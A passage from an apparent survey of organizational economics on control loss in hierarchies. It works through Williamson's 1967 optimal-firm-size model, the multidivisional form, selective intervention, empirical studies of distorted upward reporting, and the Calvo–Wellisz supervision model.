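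Loyalty would not remove the leader's preconceptions from the reports either. Webb described experimental evidence that people fit new information to their recent experience, expectations and existing commitments. He considered this usually useful and innocent, because next month normally resembles this month, but it leads to errors when conditions change fast. These errors favor what people expect, whether good or bad. Loyal officials who expected a harvest to fail would notice every sign of failure and might be slow to report a recovery. Downs's claim that the top sees too rosy a picture therefore holds only if officials are self-interested, or at least if the organization already expects to succeed.

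The deliberate part of authority leakage would disappear, along with the fear of investigators. But this requires loyalty to the head's own goals. Other kinds of loyalty aren't enough, since Downs's zealots and advocates are loyal too. An advocate may hide his department's failures out of devotion to it, and even a statesman might quietly ignore an order that he thought bad for the country.

Deliberate distortion can also follow from motives other than those Downs listed. The economist Albert Breton assumed that bureaucrats want to maximize the relative size of their bureaus, and he too concluded that, to look good to their superiors, they withhold or alter both the reports going up and the commands coming down. Evidence that an agency distorts its reports would therefore support Downs's general argument without showing that his five types are the right ones.

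## Williamson, 1967: control loss sets a limit on the size of a firm

Downs held that the people at the top lose control as an organization grows, but he did not work out how fast this happens or when the loss outweighs the gains from growth. Williamson answered both questions with a short model in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He had trained in the early 1960s at Carnegie, where Herbert Simon and others taught that economics and the study of organizations should inform each other, as he recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009). Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reprint the model and much of the reasoning behind it.

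### Giving up depth for breadth

Suppose the head of a company with ten foundries spends four hours a week on each. The company grows to a hundred foundries, and he puts ten regional managers between himself and the foundry managers. He still has only 40 hours a week, so each foundry now gets 24 minutes, and he hears about it secondhand. In Williamson's phrase, he "trades off breadth for depth", commanding more resources but knowing less about how each is used.

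The head knows less for two reasons. One more person retells every report, so its quality falls, as in Bartlett's chains. He was also fully occupied before the expansion, so he can take in news from the new foundries only by giving up detail about the old ones. His orders become less detailed because they cover more foundries, and their quality falls because they too pass through one more person.

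Neither problem requires anyone to be lazy or dishonest, so Williamson expected control loss even among people who share the same goals. A good bonus scheme can reduce the loss but can't eliminate it.

Williamson also assumed that superiors are normally more competent than their subordinates. Otherwise a firm would lose little by letting the foundries decide for themselves. And he assumed that the firm had already exhausted the gains from specialization, so further growth would not lower production costs.

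### The model

Williamson measured control by the compliance parameter, α, the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. A worker who misunderstands an order lowers α just as much as one who ignores it, so the parameter measures more than obedience, despite its name.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of layers, which the firm chooses |
| s | Span of control, the same for every superior |
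| α | Compliance parameter, between 0 and 1, the same at every link |
| w₀ | Wage of a production worker |
| β | A superior's wage divided by that of his direct subordinate, greater than 1 |
| P | Price of one unit of output |
| r | Cost of materials and other non-wage inputs per unit of output |
| Q | Output |

The top layer has one member, the next has s, the one below that s², and the bottom layer has sⁿ⁻¹ workers. Only these workers produce anything. The head's intentions cross n − 1 links to reach them, so a fraction αⁿ⁻¹ of their work serves his purposes. If one unit of output is what a fully controlled worker would make, then

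Q = sⁿ⁻¹ × αⁿ⁻¹ = (αs)ⁿ⁻¹

After materials and other non-wage costs, this output is worth (P − r)(αs)ⁿ⁻¹.

The firm pays everyone in full, however much of their work goes astray. A foreman one layer above the workers earns βw₀, his superior earns β²w₀, and so on up to the head, who earns βⁿ⁻¹w₀. Multiplying each wage by the number of people who receive it and adding up the layers gives

Wage bill = w₀(sⁿ⁻¹ + βsⁿ⁻² + … + βⁿ⁻¹) = w₀(sⁿ − βⁿ)/(s − β)

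The model leaves out βⁿ because it is tiny compared with sⁿ. With five layers, a span of 10 and a β of 1.5, this changes the wage bill by less than a hundredth of 1 percent. Net revenue is then

P(αs)ⁿ⁻¹ − w₀sⁿ/(s − β) − r(αs)ⁿ⁻¹

To find the best number of layers, treat n as if it could take any value, and find the point where a small increase in n adds as much to wages as to the value of output. Since the derivative of xⁿ with respect to n is xⁿ ln x, that point satisfies

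(P − r)(αs)ⁿ⁻¹ ln(αs) = w₀ [sⁿ/(s − β)] ln s

Dividing both sides by (P − r)sⁿ⁻¹ ln(αs) leaves

αⁿ⁻¹ = [w₀/(P − r)] × [s/(s − β)] × [ln s/ln(αs)]

and taking logarithms gives the best number of layers, n*:

n* = 1 + (1/ln α) × [ln(w₀/(P − r)) + ln(s/(s − β)) + ln(ln s/ln(αs))]

This is a maximum because the second derivative at that point is negative. It equals the growth in wages, w₀[sⁿ/(s − β)] ln s, multiplied by ln α, which is negative whenever α is below 1. The formula also requires αs to be greater than 1. Otherwise, adding a layer would not raise output even though it multiplied the workforce.

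### Why growth stops paying

The formula is easier to follow for a single worker. He produces output worth (P − r)αⁿ⁻¹ and costs the firm w₀ × s/(s − β), including his share of the pay of the managers above him. As the firm adds layers, the value of his output falls but his cost stays the same. The firm breaks even when the value of his output equals his cost.

The term ln(w₀/(P − r)) compares wages with the value of a unit of output after other costs. When wages are low relative to that value, the firm can tolerate more wasted work and so can have more layers. The logarithm is then more negative, and dividing it by ln α, which is also negative, raises n*.

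The term ln(s/(s − β)) represents the cost of management. With a span of 10 and a β of 1.5, s/(s − β) is 1.18, so managers add about 18 percent to the workers' wages. A wider span lowers this cost, and a steeper pay scale raises it.

Together, these two terms give the number of layers at which the firm breaks even. The remaining term, ln(ln s/ln(αs)), reduces that number to the most profitable one. With a span of 10 and an α between 0.80 and 0.99, the reduction is slightly less than half a layer, so the most profitable firm in the model is always close to breaking even.

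Management costs alone would not stop the firm from growing. Martin Beckmann found in 1960 that managers' pay rises roughly in proportion to the size of the firm, and concluded that it can't limit that size, according to Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*. In Williamson's model, too, a profitable firm with an α of 1 would grow forever. Growth stops being profitable because each new link wastes more of the work the firm pays for. Tullock's dictator, by contrast, could always gain from another layer because misdirected acts did him no harm.

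### A worked example

Suppose the span is 10, β is 1.5, α is 0.90, and a worker's wage w₀ is half of P − r. The three logarithms are then −0.693, 0.163 and 0.047, which add up to −0.484. Dividing by ln 0.90, which is −0.1054, gives 4.59, and adding 1 gives an n* of 5.59.

No firm can have 0.59 of a layer, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the wrong answer here. If P − r is 1, five layers bring in a net revenue of 679 and six layers only 226. A seventh layer turns this into a loss of about 57,000. The best choice is therefore five layers with 10,000 workers. The same calculation for other values of α gives:

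| α | n* | Best whole number of layers | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.9 | 3 | 100 |
| 0.85 | 3.8 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 5.6 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 0.91 | 6.2 | 6 | 100,000 |
| 0.92 | 6.9 | 7 | 1 million |
| 0.95 | 10.9 | 11 | 10 billion |
| 0.99 | 53.4 | 53 | 10⁵² |

Between 0.90 and 0.92, each additional percentage point of α makes the optimal firm size ten times larger. At 0.95, the firm would need more workers than there are people on Earth, and at 0.99, more than there are atoms in the planet. As α approaches 1, the optimal size grows without limit.

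Predicting the size of a real firm from the model would therefore require measuring α to within about a percentage point. That would be very hard, because α combines everything that subordinates misunderstand, forget and ignore. The prediction also depends on the firm's margins. With α at 0.90, n* is 2.4 if a worker earns 70% of P − r, but 12.2 if he earns 25%. A firm with 12 layers would have 100 billion workers, so even substantial control loss sets no practical limit when margins are high. A real firm's output would drive down the price long before the firm reached that size, but the model holds P fixed.

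The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Williamson showed that the best number of layers rises with α, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn add that it falls to one if α drops far enough, which in this example means below 0.625. A person working alone then brings in more than a boss with ten workers, so there is no reason to form a firm.

### Equal losses, no correction and a fixed span

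The model uses the same α at every link, but it can easily allow α to vary, because the share of the head's intentions that reaches the workers is the product of the values at each link. Four links at 0.95 and one at 0.60 leave 49 percent, about as much as five links at 0.87. The position of the bad link doesn't affect this share. But a firm with one bad link should probably repair it, whereas a firm with five mediocre links might do better to remove a layer.

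Williamson also assumed that losses accumulate with nothing systematically correcting them, which Marris and Mueller disputed. A foreman who questions an order that makes no sense can restore some of what was lost at an earlier link. If that happens often, α for the whole chain is higher than a study of separate links would suggest, and the table shows how much even a small increase can matter.

In real firms, the span varies by level. *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations* (2019) describes a pattern found in many Fortune 500 companies. Vice-presidents oversee 8 or 9 senior directors, who each oversee 6 to 8 directors. Spans narrow to 3 to 6 in the middle levels, then widen to 8 to 14 employees per supervisor at the bottom. Taking the middle of each range, one vice-president is six links above about 88,000 employees. A uniform span of 6.7 would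 produce the same number over six links, so the uneven spans wouldn't change output in the model. They would reduce the wage bill, because the wide span at the bottom means about 11 managers per 100 workers, compared with 18 under the uniform span. Assuming a fixed span does little harm unless α depends on the span.

Williamson also took the span of control and the pay scale as given, as *Compensation and Control in Organizations* (2002) points out, so his basic model doesn't show whether a firm could escape the limit by paying for better managers. Calvo and Wellisz objected that whether a limit exists at all depends on how superiors supervise.

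The model also assumes that α stays constant over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a boss and a completely honest worker whose mistakes compound. A badly informed boss asks the wrong questions, and the answers leave her even worse informed. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, control collapsed suddenly and permanently, and in longer runs the other two collapsed as well. From this they conjecture that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable.

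But their first version of the simulation produced no collapses. Collapses appeared only after they raised one term to the power of 1.2, which assumes that the worker's answers deteriorate more than in proportion to the boss's questions. They defend the change with experiments suggesting that people distort material more when it makes less sense to them. This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish an exponent of 1.2. They also say that the model proves nothing, though it does show that an organization could lose control without adding layers.

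### When a wider span lowers α

Williamson also developed a version in which α depends on the average span of control, so widening the span removes links but increases the control lost at each remaining link.

Suppose that a firm has 4,096 workers and that α falls by 1.25 percentage points for each subordinate a superior has. With the same wages and prices as before, and P − r again set to 1, three possible spans compare as follows:

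| Span | Links | α | Share of intentions carried out | Wage cost per worker | Net revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.55 | −0.04 |

The narrowest span gives the head the most control, even though it has two more links than the span of 8. However, it requires so many managers that the firm loses money. The widest span costs the least but wastes almost half of the work. Only the span of 8 is profitable. If α fell more slowly as the span widened, the span of 16 could be the best. With an α of 0.85, for example, it would keep 61 percent of the head's intentions and earn 0.06 per worker.

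This weakens the case for flattening a hierarchy just to shorten the chain of command. Better supervision tools could change this trade-off by letting a manager oversee more people without understanding each of them less.

### The multidivisional form

The worked example also suggests that an owner could get around the limit by splitting the firm. At an α of 0.90, a firm with 10,000 workers and five layers has a net revenue of 679. Ten separate firms with 1,000 workers and four layers would earn 141 each, or 1,411 together. But the owner would have to leave the ten heads alone, because directing them as closely as they direct their own subordinates would restore the fifth layer and its losses.

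Large American companies had already tried something similar. In *Strategy and Structure*, the business historian Alfred Chandler described how they moved from a unitary form, with one department for each function, to a multidivisional form, with one division for each product, brand or region. Williamson recalled in *Microanalytic Business History* that until he read Chandler, he had not considered that changing a firm's internal structure might curb managers' pursuit of their own aims.

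If stoves are selling badly in a unitary firm, the sales department may blame their quality and the factory may blame the salesmen. Both reports have to go to the head of the company, because nobody below him is responsible for stoves as a whole. He also has to settle similar disputes about every other product. Williamson argued that the volume and complexity of such demands could overwhelm the top managers of a large unitary firm, and that department heads sometimes put their departments' goals ahead of the firm's.

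In a multidivisional firm, the head of the stove division settles the dispute. Most divisions are profit centers, each with its own revenues, costs and profit. Above them, a general office of senior executives and financial staff monitors the divisions, divides money among them and plans for the long term. Routine messages cross fewer links, and senior executives can judge a division by its profit without following every decision. Chandler thought the main advantage was that executives who no longer ran daily operations had time to think about the company as a whole.

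A holding company also has divisions, but it has little or no general office. Williamson considered it not much more than a corporate shell, since nobody at the top examines the divisions closely or moves money to where it would earn the most. The multidivisional firm does both, and he compared it to a miniature capital market.

If the ten groups of 1,000 workers became divisions, their general office could cost as much as the wages of about 1,460 workers before the company's net revenue fell to that of the single hierarchy. But this assumes that the general office needs only a profit figure from each division, and that the figure is reliable. A division can raise this year's profit by neglecting its machines. And if two divisions share a factory or sell to each other, their profits depend partly on the prices accountants choose.

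The economists Scherer and Ross found that studies of the form's economic success had mixed results, according to *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* (2005), a set of reading notes. According to the same notes, General Motors, one of Chandler's main examples, had been in difficulty since at least the 1940s, possibly because its structure was too rigid. The historical cases may also make the form look better than it is, because business records mostly preserve successes, as Williamson complained.

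Control loss also became a smaller part of Williamson's own explanation. Canbäck (1997), in *Limits of Firm Size*, finds four disadvantages of size in Williamson's 1975 book. Messages become distorted as they pass between layers, senior managers become less accountable, employees feel less involved, and large firms have trouble rewarding good work. Under this broader theory, which Canbäck later tested, a firm could be too large even if it transmitted every message perfectly.

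### Selective intervention

The calculation that favored dividing 10,000 workers into ten firms also favors dividing them further, until each person works alone. The 1967 model includes no savings from coordination, so it can't show why the workers should belong to one company at all. If coordination does bring savings, an owner could leave the parts of his company alone most of the time and step in only when coordination would help. It's then unclear why one large firm can't do at least as well as many small ones, and sometimes better.

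Williamson addressed this question in 1985, in a chapter reprinted in *The limits of firms* by Williamson, Kroszner and Putterman (2009). He noted that economies of scale don't answer it. If an outside supplier makes parts cheaply because it serves many customers, a firm that buys the supplier can keep serving those customers.

Williamson called the owner's policy selective intervention. If a firm could carry it out, a merged company would never do worse than two separate ones and would sometimes do better. By the same reasoning, companies could keep merging until the whole economy was one firm. Since this doesn't happen, the policy must fail somewhere.

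Williamson located the failure in four promises. Suppose that a car maker buys the foundry that supplies its engine castings:

- The car maker promises that the foundry's managers will keep the foundry's profit, as they did before. But it now controls the accounts, and can reduce that profit by charging more for depreciation or paying less for castings.
- The foundry's managers promise to look after the furnaces, which now belong to the car maker. If they skip maintenance to increase this year's profit, the damage appears late and is hard to prove.
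- The car maker promises to give orders only when this benefits the two together. But it also decides whether such an occasion has arisen.
- The car maker promises to reveal the gains from intervening and share them as agreed, although it can misstate them too.

Someone has to enforce these promises. Two independent companies could take a dispute over them to court, but courts generally refuse to hear disputes between two divisions of the same firm. The foundry would have to appeal to its owner, who is the other party to the dispute.

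Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, compared the problem to that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Williamson added that the crew should loosen the ropes if the ship is in danger. This exception might save the ship, but Odysseus could also use it to get free by shouting about a false threat. He knows the sea better than anyone aboard, so the crew can't tell whether his warning is sincere.

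The firm therefore weakens the incentives that cause the trouble. It pays the foundry's managers more like employees, whatever the foundry earns, and supervises them more closely. The managers then have less reason to neglect the furnaces or fight over the price of castings, but also less reason to work hard, and the supervision costs money. Williamson concluded that a merger is worth these drawbacks mainly when two businesses depend heavily on each other and often have to adapt together, as when the foundry owns molds that fit only one company's engines. He cited General Motors' purchase of the computer services firm EDS as an unusual attempt to preserve strong incentives after a merger. The attempt led to long disputes, partly over the prices General Motors proposed to pay EDS.

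Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained the drawbacks of a merger differently in 1986. In their theory, as Williamson describes it, ownership is the right to make the decisions that a contract leaves open. Who holds that right affects how much each side invests beforehand. A foundry manager, for example, may not bother to develop a better casting if the car maker can later decide how to use it. A merger can therefore discourage investment even if it adds no bureaucracy, and the effect depends on which company buys the other. Williamson thought it mattered little who bought whom, because strong incentives would disappear either way.

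Control loss depends on a long chain, but the problem of selective intervention can arise across the single link between a car maker and its foundry, so raising α at every link would not necessarily solve it. Information still matters, because Williamson allowed that the promises might hold if both sides and a costless arbiter all knew the same facts. But even if the foundry knew that the car maker was cheating, it would need someone else to establish this and enforce the agreement.

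Economists disagree about how serious the problem is. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, called it one of the most difficult notions in the theory of the firm. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, wrote that not everyone accepts Williamson's argument or even understands it the same way. “Impossible” seems too strong, because an owner who expects to buy more companies might keep his promises to protect his reputation.

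*More on Selective Intervention* describes a case study of Oticon, a Danish hearing-aid maker that experimented with a very flat, decentralized organization. Its managers intervened in ways that made the experiment hard to sustain. The essay also suggests that a steep hierarchy may reduce this problem, because top managers are further from the details and find it harder to interfere. In the 1967 model, all control loss is waste, but some of the lost orders may be ones that the head had promised not to give.

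## Tests on people and firms, from the 1950s to the 2020s

Williamson did not measure α, and neither Tullock nor Downs measured how much of a report is lost at each link. Other researchers have measured parts of the problem, such as how much subordinates tell a superior, which details drop out of a spoken message, and whether large firms do worse than smaller ones.

### What subordinates tell their superiors

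In 1958 the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about systematic error by people who act as links in communication systems. Fulk and Mani, who studied communication between superiors and subordinates, follow him in defining distortion as modifying messages on their way to a receiver. Random errors mostly cancel out when reports are added together, but systematic errors do not. If twenty foremen all understate their scrap by 10 percent, the total is 10 percent too low, and adding more foremen who do the same does not correct it.

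Barndt's *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (1981) reviewed laboratory studies that measured how much information subordinates leave out. Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts (1974) had people play managers in a personnel department. David Boyles and Harvey Wicker (1977) had people play roles in research and development projects. In both studies, independent judges decided beforehand which items of information were important.

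| Share passed to the superior | O'Reilly and Roberts | Boyles and Wicker, first experiment | Boyles and Wicker, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All information | 73% | 54% | 65% |
| Important information | 72% | 63% | 77% |
| Unimportant information | About the same | About 32% | About 35% |

Barndt does not give the last row, but it follows from his other figures. The subordinates in Boyles and Wicker's study screened their reports with some success, passing on important items about twice as often as unimportant ones. Those in O'Reilly and Roberts's study seem not to have screened by importance at all. Only Boyles and Wicker's study therefore gives some support to the usual defence of a hierarchy, that each rank forwards the most important facts.

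These experiments covered a single link. If every link passed on 72 percent of the important items, only 14 percent would remain after six links, but the real figure could be much higher, because an item that one person thinks worth reporting will probably strike the next person that way too. The 0.72 is also not an estimate of α, since subordinates can leave a quarter of the facts out of their reports and still do nearly everything they are told. In the worked example of Williamson's model, an α of 0.72 would make the best firm a boss with ten workers, and far larger firms survive.

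Tullock and Downs expected people who want promotion to distort their reports most, but the evidence is mixed. According to Barndt, William Read (1962) found that subordinates who hoped to rise reported less accurately. John Athanassiades (1973) found more distortion among people with a strong drive to advance, and also among those who felt insecure. But a 1977 study of four organizations concluded that ambition mattered little, and so did O'Reilly in 1978, after finding only a weak relationship between ambition and distortion.

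Trust in the superior was a better predictor. In all four studies Barndt cites on this point, subordinates who trusted their superior reported more openly or accurately. This doesn't refute Tullock, because people presumably trust a superior who doesn't punish them for bad news, and even an ambitious subordinate has little reason to hide bad news from such a superior. Trust and honesty may also reinforce each other, so a correlation can't show that a manager who wins his staff's trust will get better reports.

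O'Reilly found that even subordinates who trusted their superior were reluctant to report bad news. People also adjust a message to its audience even when no promotion is at stake. Manis (1974) asked people to relay the main points of a message on a controversial issue to a peer, and their summaries leaned toward the views the peer seemed to hold.

In *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, Tourish surveyed 146 staff of a health care organization, interviewed 15 and held six focus groups. Informal feedback to superiors was mostly absent, and what there was was too positive. Senior managers thought they received more of this feedback than they did. They were unaware of the distortion, unwilling to consider that it might exist, and discouraged criticism. This is close to what Boulding and Downs described, although the study covers one organization and relies on what its members said about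 each other. *Can we talk?* (2021), a later survey of a large health care organization, suggests that a good relationship with a superior, in which employees feel empowered, makes them less likely to withhold bad news.

### Control by results and control by watching

In 1978 the management scholar William Ouchi published a study of how control passes down a hierarchy. He combined 2,363 questionnaires into figures for 215 departments and distinguished behavior control, in which a superior watches how people work, from output control, in which the superior measures what they produce. A sales manager uses behavior control when he listens to a clerk talking to a customer, and output control when he adds up the clerk's sales.

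Output control passed through three levels of the hierarchy with relatively little loss. Managers whose superiors judged them by results tended to judge their own subordinates by results. Behavior control showed almost no consistency between levels. Managers whose bosses watched them closely were little more likely than others to watch their own staff closely. Ouchi's further analysis suggested that behavior control depends on local conditions. For example, a supervisor of apprentices has to watch them at work, while a supervisor of specialists may not understand what he sees.

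This counts against using a single α for everything a superior wants. Suppose that half of a superior's intentions can be stated as measurable targets, and that 98 percent of these survive each link. The other half concern how people should work, and only 80 percent of these survive each link. After four links, 92 percent of the targets and 41 percent of the other instructions remain, or 67 percent overall. A single α of 0.903 gives the same total. But over eight links that α gives 44 percent, while the two separate rates give 51 percent, because the targets are lost more slowly than the single α implies.

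The mix of what gets through also changes on the way down. At these invented rates, targets make up half of what the head of the firm wants but more than four fifths of what reaches the bottom after eight links. A head who wanted both good sales and honest dealing with customers would get mostly sales. Ouchi's related study of 78 retail department store companies supported the view that companies turn to output measures as they grow, which makes sense if little else gets through a long chain intact.

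Ouchi's result is a limited test of Williamson's model because he measured whether neighbouring levels used the same kind of control, not whether subordinates did what their superiors wanted. A foreman who supervises differently from his boss to suit his workers better would look inconsistent in Ouchi's data, yet he might be doing exactly what the boss wants. The almost complete lack of consistency in behavior control is therefore not evidence that α is close to zero.

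### What drops out of a spoken message

Laing (1980), in *Communication and its constraints on the structure of organisations*, came closer to testing Tullock's whispering game. He had a series of people pass on spoken information, and sorted its content into 21 types to measure what was lost. As in Bartlett's chains, some distortions reversed a message, producing the opposite of the required effect. Laing then related the losses to the size and structure of organizations, as Tullock had done without measurements.

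Laing also found critical levels of loss, which were related to whether people believed they could act on the information. Williamson's model has no such level, and output falls smoothly as more of the head's intentions are lost. If a critical level exists, a message that has lost more than that may do less harm than one that has lost slightly less. A foreman will ask about an order he can't understand, but he will carry out a garbled one that seems complete.

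Some kinds of information are much more easily lost in retelling than others. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) ran online experiments with more than 5,000 people to compare how well a claim and the information about its reliability survive retelling. Participants listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. The forecast predicted either a rise or a fall, and it sounded either reliable or unreliable, depending on factors such as the speaker's confidence, credentials and evidence. Other people heard either the original or a retold version and stated what they believed. Participants who retold a forecast earned more if their version changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the original did, so they had no reason to mislead anyone.

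People who heard the originals placed the high forecasts 1.37 standard deviations above the low ones (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). Among people who heard a retold version, the gap was 0.88, about a third smaller. The gap between reliable and unreliable forecasts shrank by about nine tenths, from 1.18 standard deviations to 0.12. Retelling made reliable forecasts sound less reliable and unreliable ones more so, until listeners could hardly tell them apart.

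People left out reliability because it didn't come to mind while they were talking. The retold messages were about half as long as the originals, but compression alone doesn't explain the omission. Fewer than 30 percent of the longest retold messages, which were about as long as the originals, mentioned reliability at all. People remembered it and could report it accurately when asked. They rated it as important as the forecast, and most expected it to be easier to communicate. When the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen to communicate both, reliability was no longer lost more than the forecast.

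Downs blamed officials' biases for policies that take too little account of uncertainty. In these experiments, people left out uncertainty at a single link, even though they had no bias to serve and plenty of room to mention it. The remedy may be simpler than Downs's four, since adding the question "How sure are you, and why?" to a report form requires no second channel or inspector. The question would not help where someone wants to sound certain.

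Organizations do lose qualifications in this way, although a real case can have several causes. Graeber and colleagues quote a RAND study of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Several qualifiers disappeared when officials turned the estimate into an executive summary, and readers treated its conclusions "increasingly definitively" as the draft went up the chain of command. Forgetfulness or a wish to please could explain this.

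### Do managers pass up less when there are more people above them?

Tullock and Williamson each used the same rate of loss at every link in their calculations, however many links there were. But that rate could depend on the height of the hierarchy. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1986 that a manager with more superiors should pass up more proposals, because someone else will catch his mistakes. Organizational psychologists expected him to pass up fewer, because he fears criticism or feels he has no influence over the outcome.

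Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested these predictions in a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. From 2006 to 2008, any employee could submit an idea for improving the company's products or processes. A middle manager judged whether the idea was useful to the whole business, only useful locally, or neither. Managers passed ideas they judged useful to the whole business up to their superiors, and kept the locally useful ones among managers of the same rank.

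The analysis covered 9,765 ideas and compared business units whose hierarchies differed in steepness. Managers in steeper units passed fewer ideas up. One more manager at a unit's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10 percent fewer ideas from below, other things being equal. Steepness had no visible effect on the ideas that managers could pursue with their peers, so managers in the steeper units were not simply more critical of ideas in general.

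If this is right, a growing firm loses more information for two reasons: it has more links, and each link passes on less. Suppose each link's fidelity is 0.90 in a firm with four links, and each added link lowers the fidelity of every link by 0.02. A firm with six links would then keep 40 percent of a message, compared with 53 percent if fidelity had stayed at 0.90.

Although the study covered many ideas, its managers came from only three business units, each with its own score for steepness, so any other difference between the units could account for part of the result. The study also did not directly measure how good the ideas were. Passing up 10 percent fewer could have lost good ideas or saved superiors time by screening out bad ones.

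Reitzig and Maciejovsky then looked for the reason in an experiment with 60 students. In each round, a student saw ten ideas, half of them good, and could precisely check the quality of six. The student chose which ideas to send to a superior played by a computer, and in some rounds that superior had another above him. Everyone shared in the profits from correct decisions. After 20 rounds, some students began to lose 400 units of experimental money for each bad idea they sent up, which represented the fear of criticism. Others began to pay 200 units for every idea they sent up, good or bad, which represented the trouble of answering questions about an idea whose fate they could not control.

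Adding a second superior had little effect on students who were fined for bad ideas, who sent up about 0.1 fewer ideas per round. Students who paid for every idea sent up about two fewer. Paying is less worthwhile with a second superior, because the direct superior also has to pay to send an idea on and is likely to stop it. Without either charge, students sent up slightly more ideas when there were two superiors, as Sah and Stiglitz predicted, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

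These students withheld good ideas because reporting them was a nuisance and seemed unlikely to lead to anything, not because they wanted to flatter anyone or hide failures. Tullock and Downs give this motive little attention. It is harder to say how common it is in companies, because the researchers chose the charges so that withholding ideas would be profitable. A smaller charge per idea might have had a much smaller effect.

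### Do large firms perform worse?

If control loss is serious, it should show up in the results of large firms. In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck looked for it in data on 784 large US manufacturers. He took four disadvantages of size from Williamson's later work, including distorted communication and weak incentives. He tested whether these grow with firm size and hurt performance, and whether economies of scale counteract them. He also tested whether the damage depends on how a firm is organized and on its asset specificity, meaning how much value its equipment and skills lose outside one particular use.

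Canbäck used structural equation models, which estimate several relationships at once and can infer things that aren't observed directly, such as bureaucratic failure, from related measures. The results supported all his hypotheses. Bureaucratic failure increased with firm size and was associated with lower growth and profitability, while economies of scale helped large firms.

This is evidence for the broad claim that management yields diminishing returns, which Knight complained his colleagues hardly ever studied. It is much weaker evidence that control loss is the cause. All four disadvantages are supposed to grow with size, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from distorted messages and how much from other disadvantages, such as poor rewards for good work.

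The data are also cross-sectional, comparing different firms over the same period rather than following each firm as it grows. A large firm may be unprofitable because it is in an old industry, or it may have become bureaucratic in response to its troubles. Firms that lost control badly enough to collapse or be broken up are missing, which would make size look less harmful than it is. And since the sample contains only large manufacturers, it provides little evidence about growth from ten workers to a thousand, where Williamson's model puts the limit if α is low.

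### How much still rests on rumors and retold stories

Downs's claim that subordinates screen and soften what they send up has the best support, with consistent evidence from laboratory experiments, questionnaires and company records. His and Tullock's view that ambition is the main reason has held up less well. Good evidence also supports Williamson's premise that people lose information even when they try to pass it on faithfully.

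The claim that these losses multiply along a chain has weaker support. Most of the studies cover one link. The evidence for longer chains comes mainly from experiments like Bartlett's and Laing's, and people may behave differently outside the laboratory. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumor in a real setting. People passed it on far more when the issue was important, and they invented new rumors around it, but the planted rumor itself showed "absolutely no indication of distortion". Schachter and Burdick noted that this differed sharply from what serial reproduction had led people to expect.

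One explanation is that people in a real setting can compare versions and ask questions, as managers in a firm can. A rumor may also be simpler than a report, and so less prone to the errors Tullock expected in complex messages. To find out whether losses in a firm multiply, researchers would have to follow the same reports through five or six levels and compare what arrived with what was sent. Ouchi studied control at three levels of working organizations, but he compared how superiors controlled their subordinates, not how reports changed on their way up.

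## Supervision and self-interest, from 1978: does control loss depend on incentives?

In Williamson's model, a subordinate carries out a fixed share, α, of his superior's wishes, and the firm can't change that share by paying him more or checking him more often. In 1978, economists began to build models in which control loss depends on the choices of subordinates who would rather not work, or who want a decision that their superior would not make if she knew what they know. In some of these models, control loss doesn't limit the size of a firm.

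### Checks without warning

*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) treats control loss as shirking. Mookherjee's survey of this literature, *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009), sets out the model. Each superior divides her time equally among her direct subordinates, so the more subordinates she has, the less likely she is to find out how much any one of them worked. The firm docks the pay of people it catches shirking and pays full wages to everyone it has not checked. Supervisors can shirk too, so someone has to check them.

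Suppose an employee needs at least $20 to make up for the effort of a day's work, which produces $200 worth of castings, and a superior can check one subordinate a day. With five subordinates, each faces a one-in-five chance of a check. He will work only if a fifth of the wage he risks losing is at least $20, so the firm has to pay him $100. An owner with five workers then makes $500 a day. With ten workers she would have to pay each $200 and would make nothing, so an owner who does all the checking herself can run only a small firm.

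She can grow by hiring supervisors on the same terms and checking them instead:

| Links | Workers | Supervisors | Value of output | Wages | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 30 | $25,000 | $15,500 | $9,500 |
| 4 | 625 | 155 | $125,000 | $78,000 | $47,000 |

Profit grows without limit because each new link repeats an arrangement that already works. A supervisor faces the same wage and the same chance of a check as a worker, so she works too, and her subordinates have the same reason to work as they did under the owner. Calvo and Wellisz proved that this holds whenever an owner earns more by supervising workers than by doing a worker's job herself, as she does here, with $500 rather than $200. If supervising paid less than working, the owner would hire no one.

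Losses don't multiply as they do in Williamson's model, because a supervisor's effort matters only in making her subordinates work, and the firm pays for that effort at every level. The firm also needs relatively few supervisors, even counting those who supervise other supervisors. If each one supervises five people, there is never more than one supervisor for every four workers.

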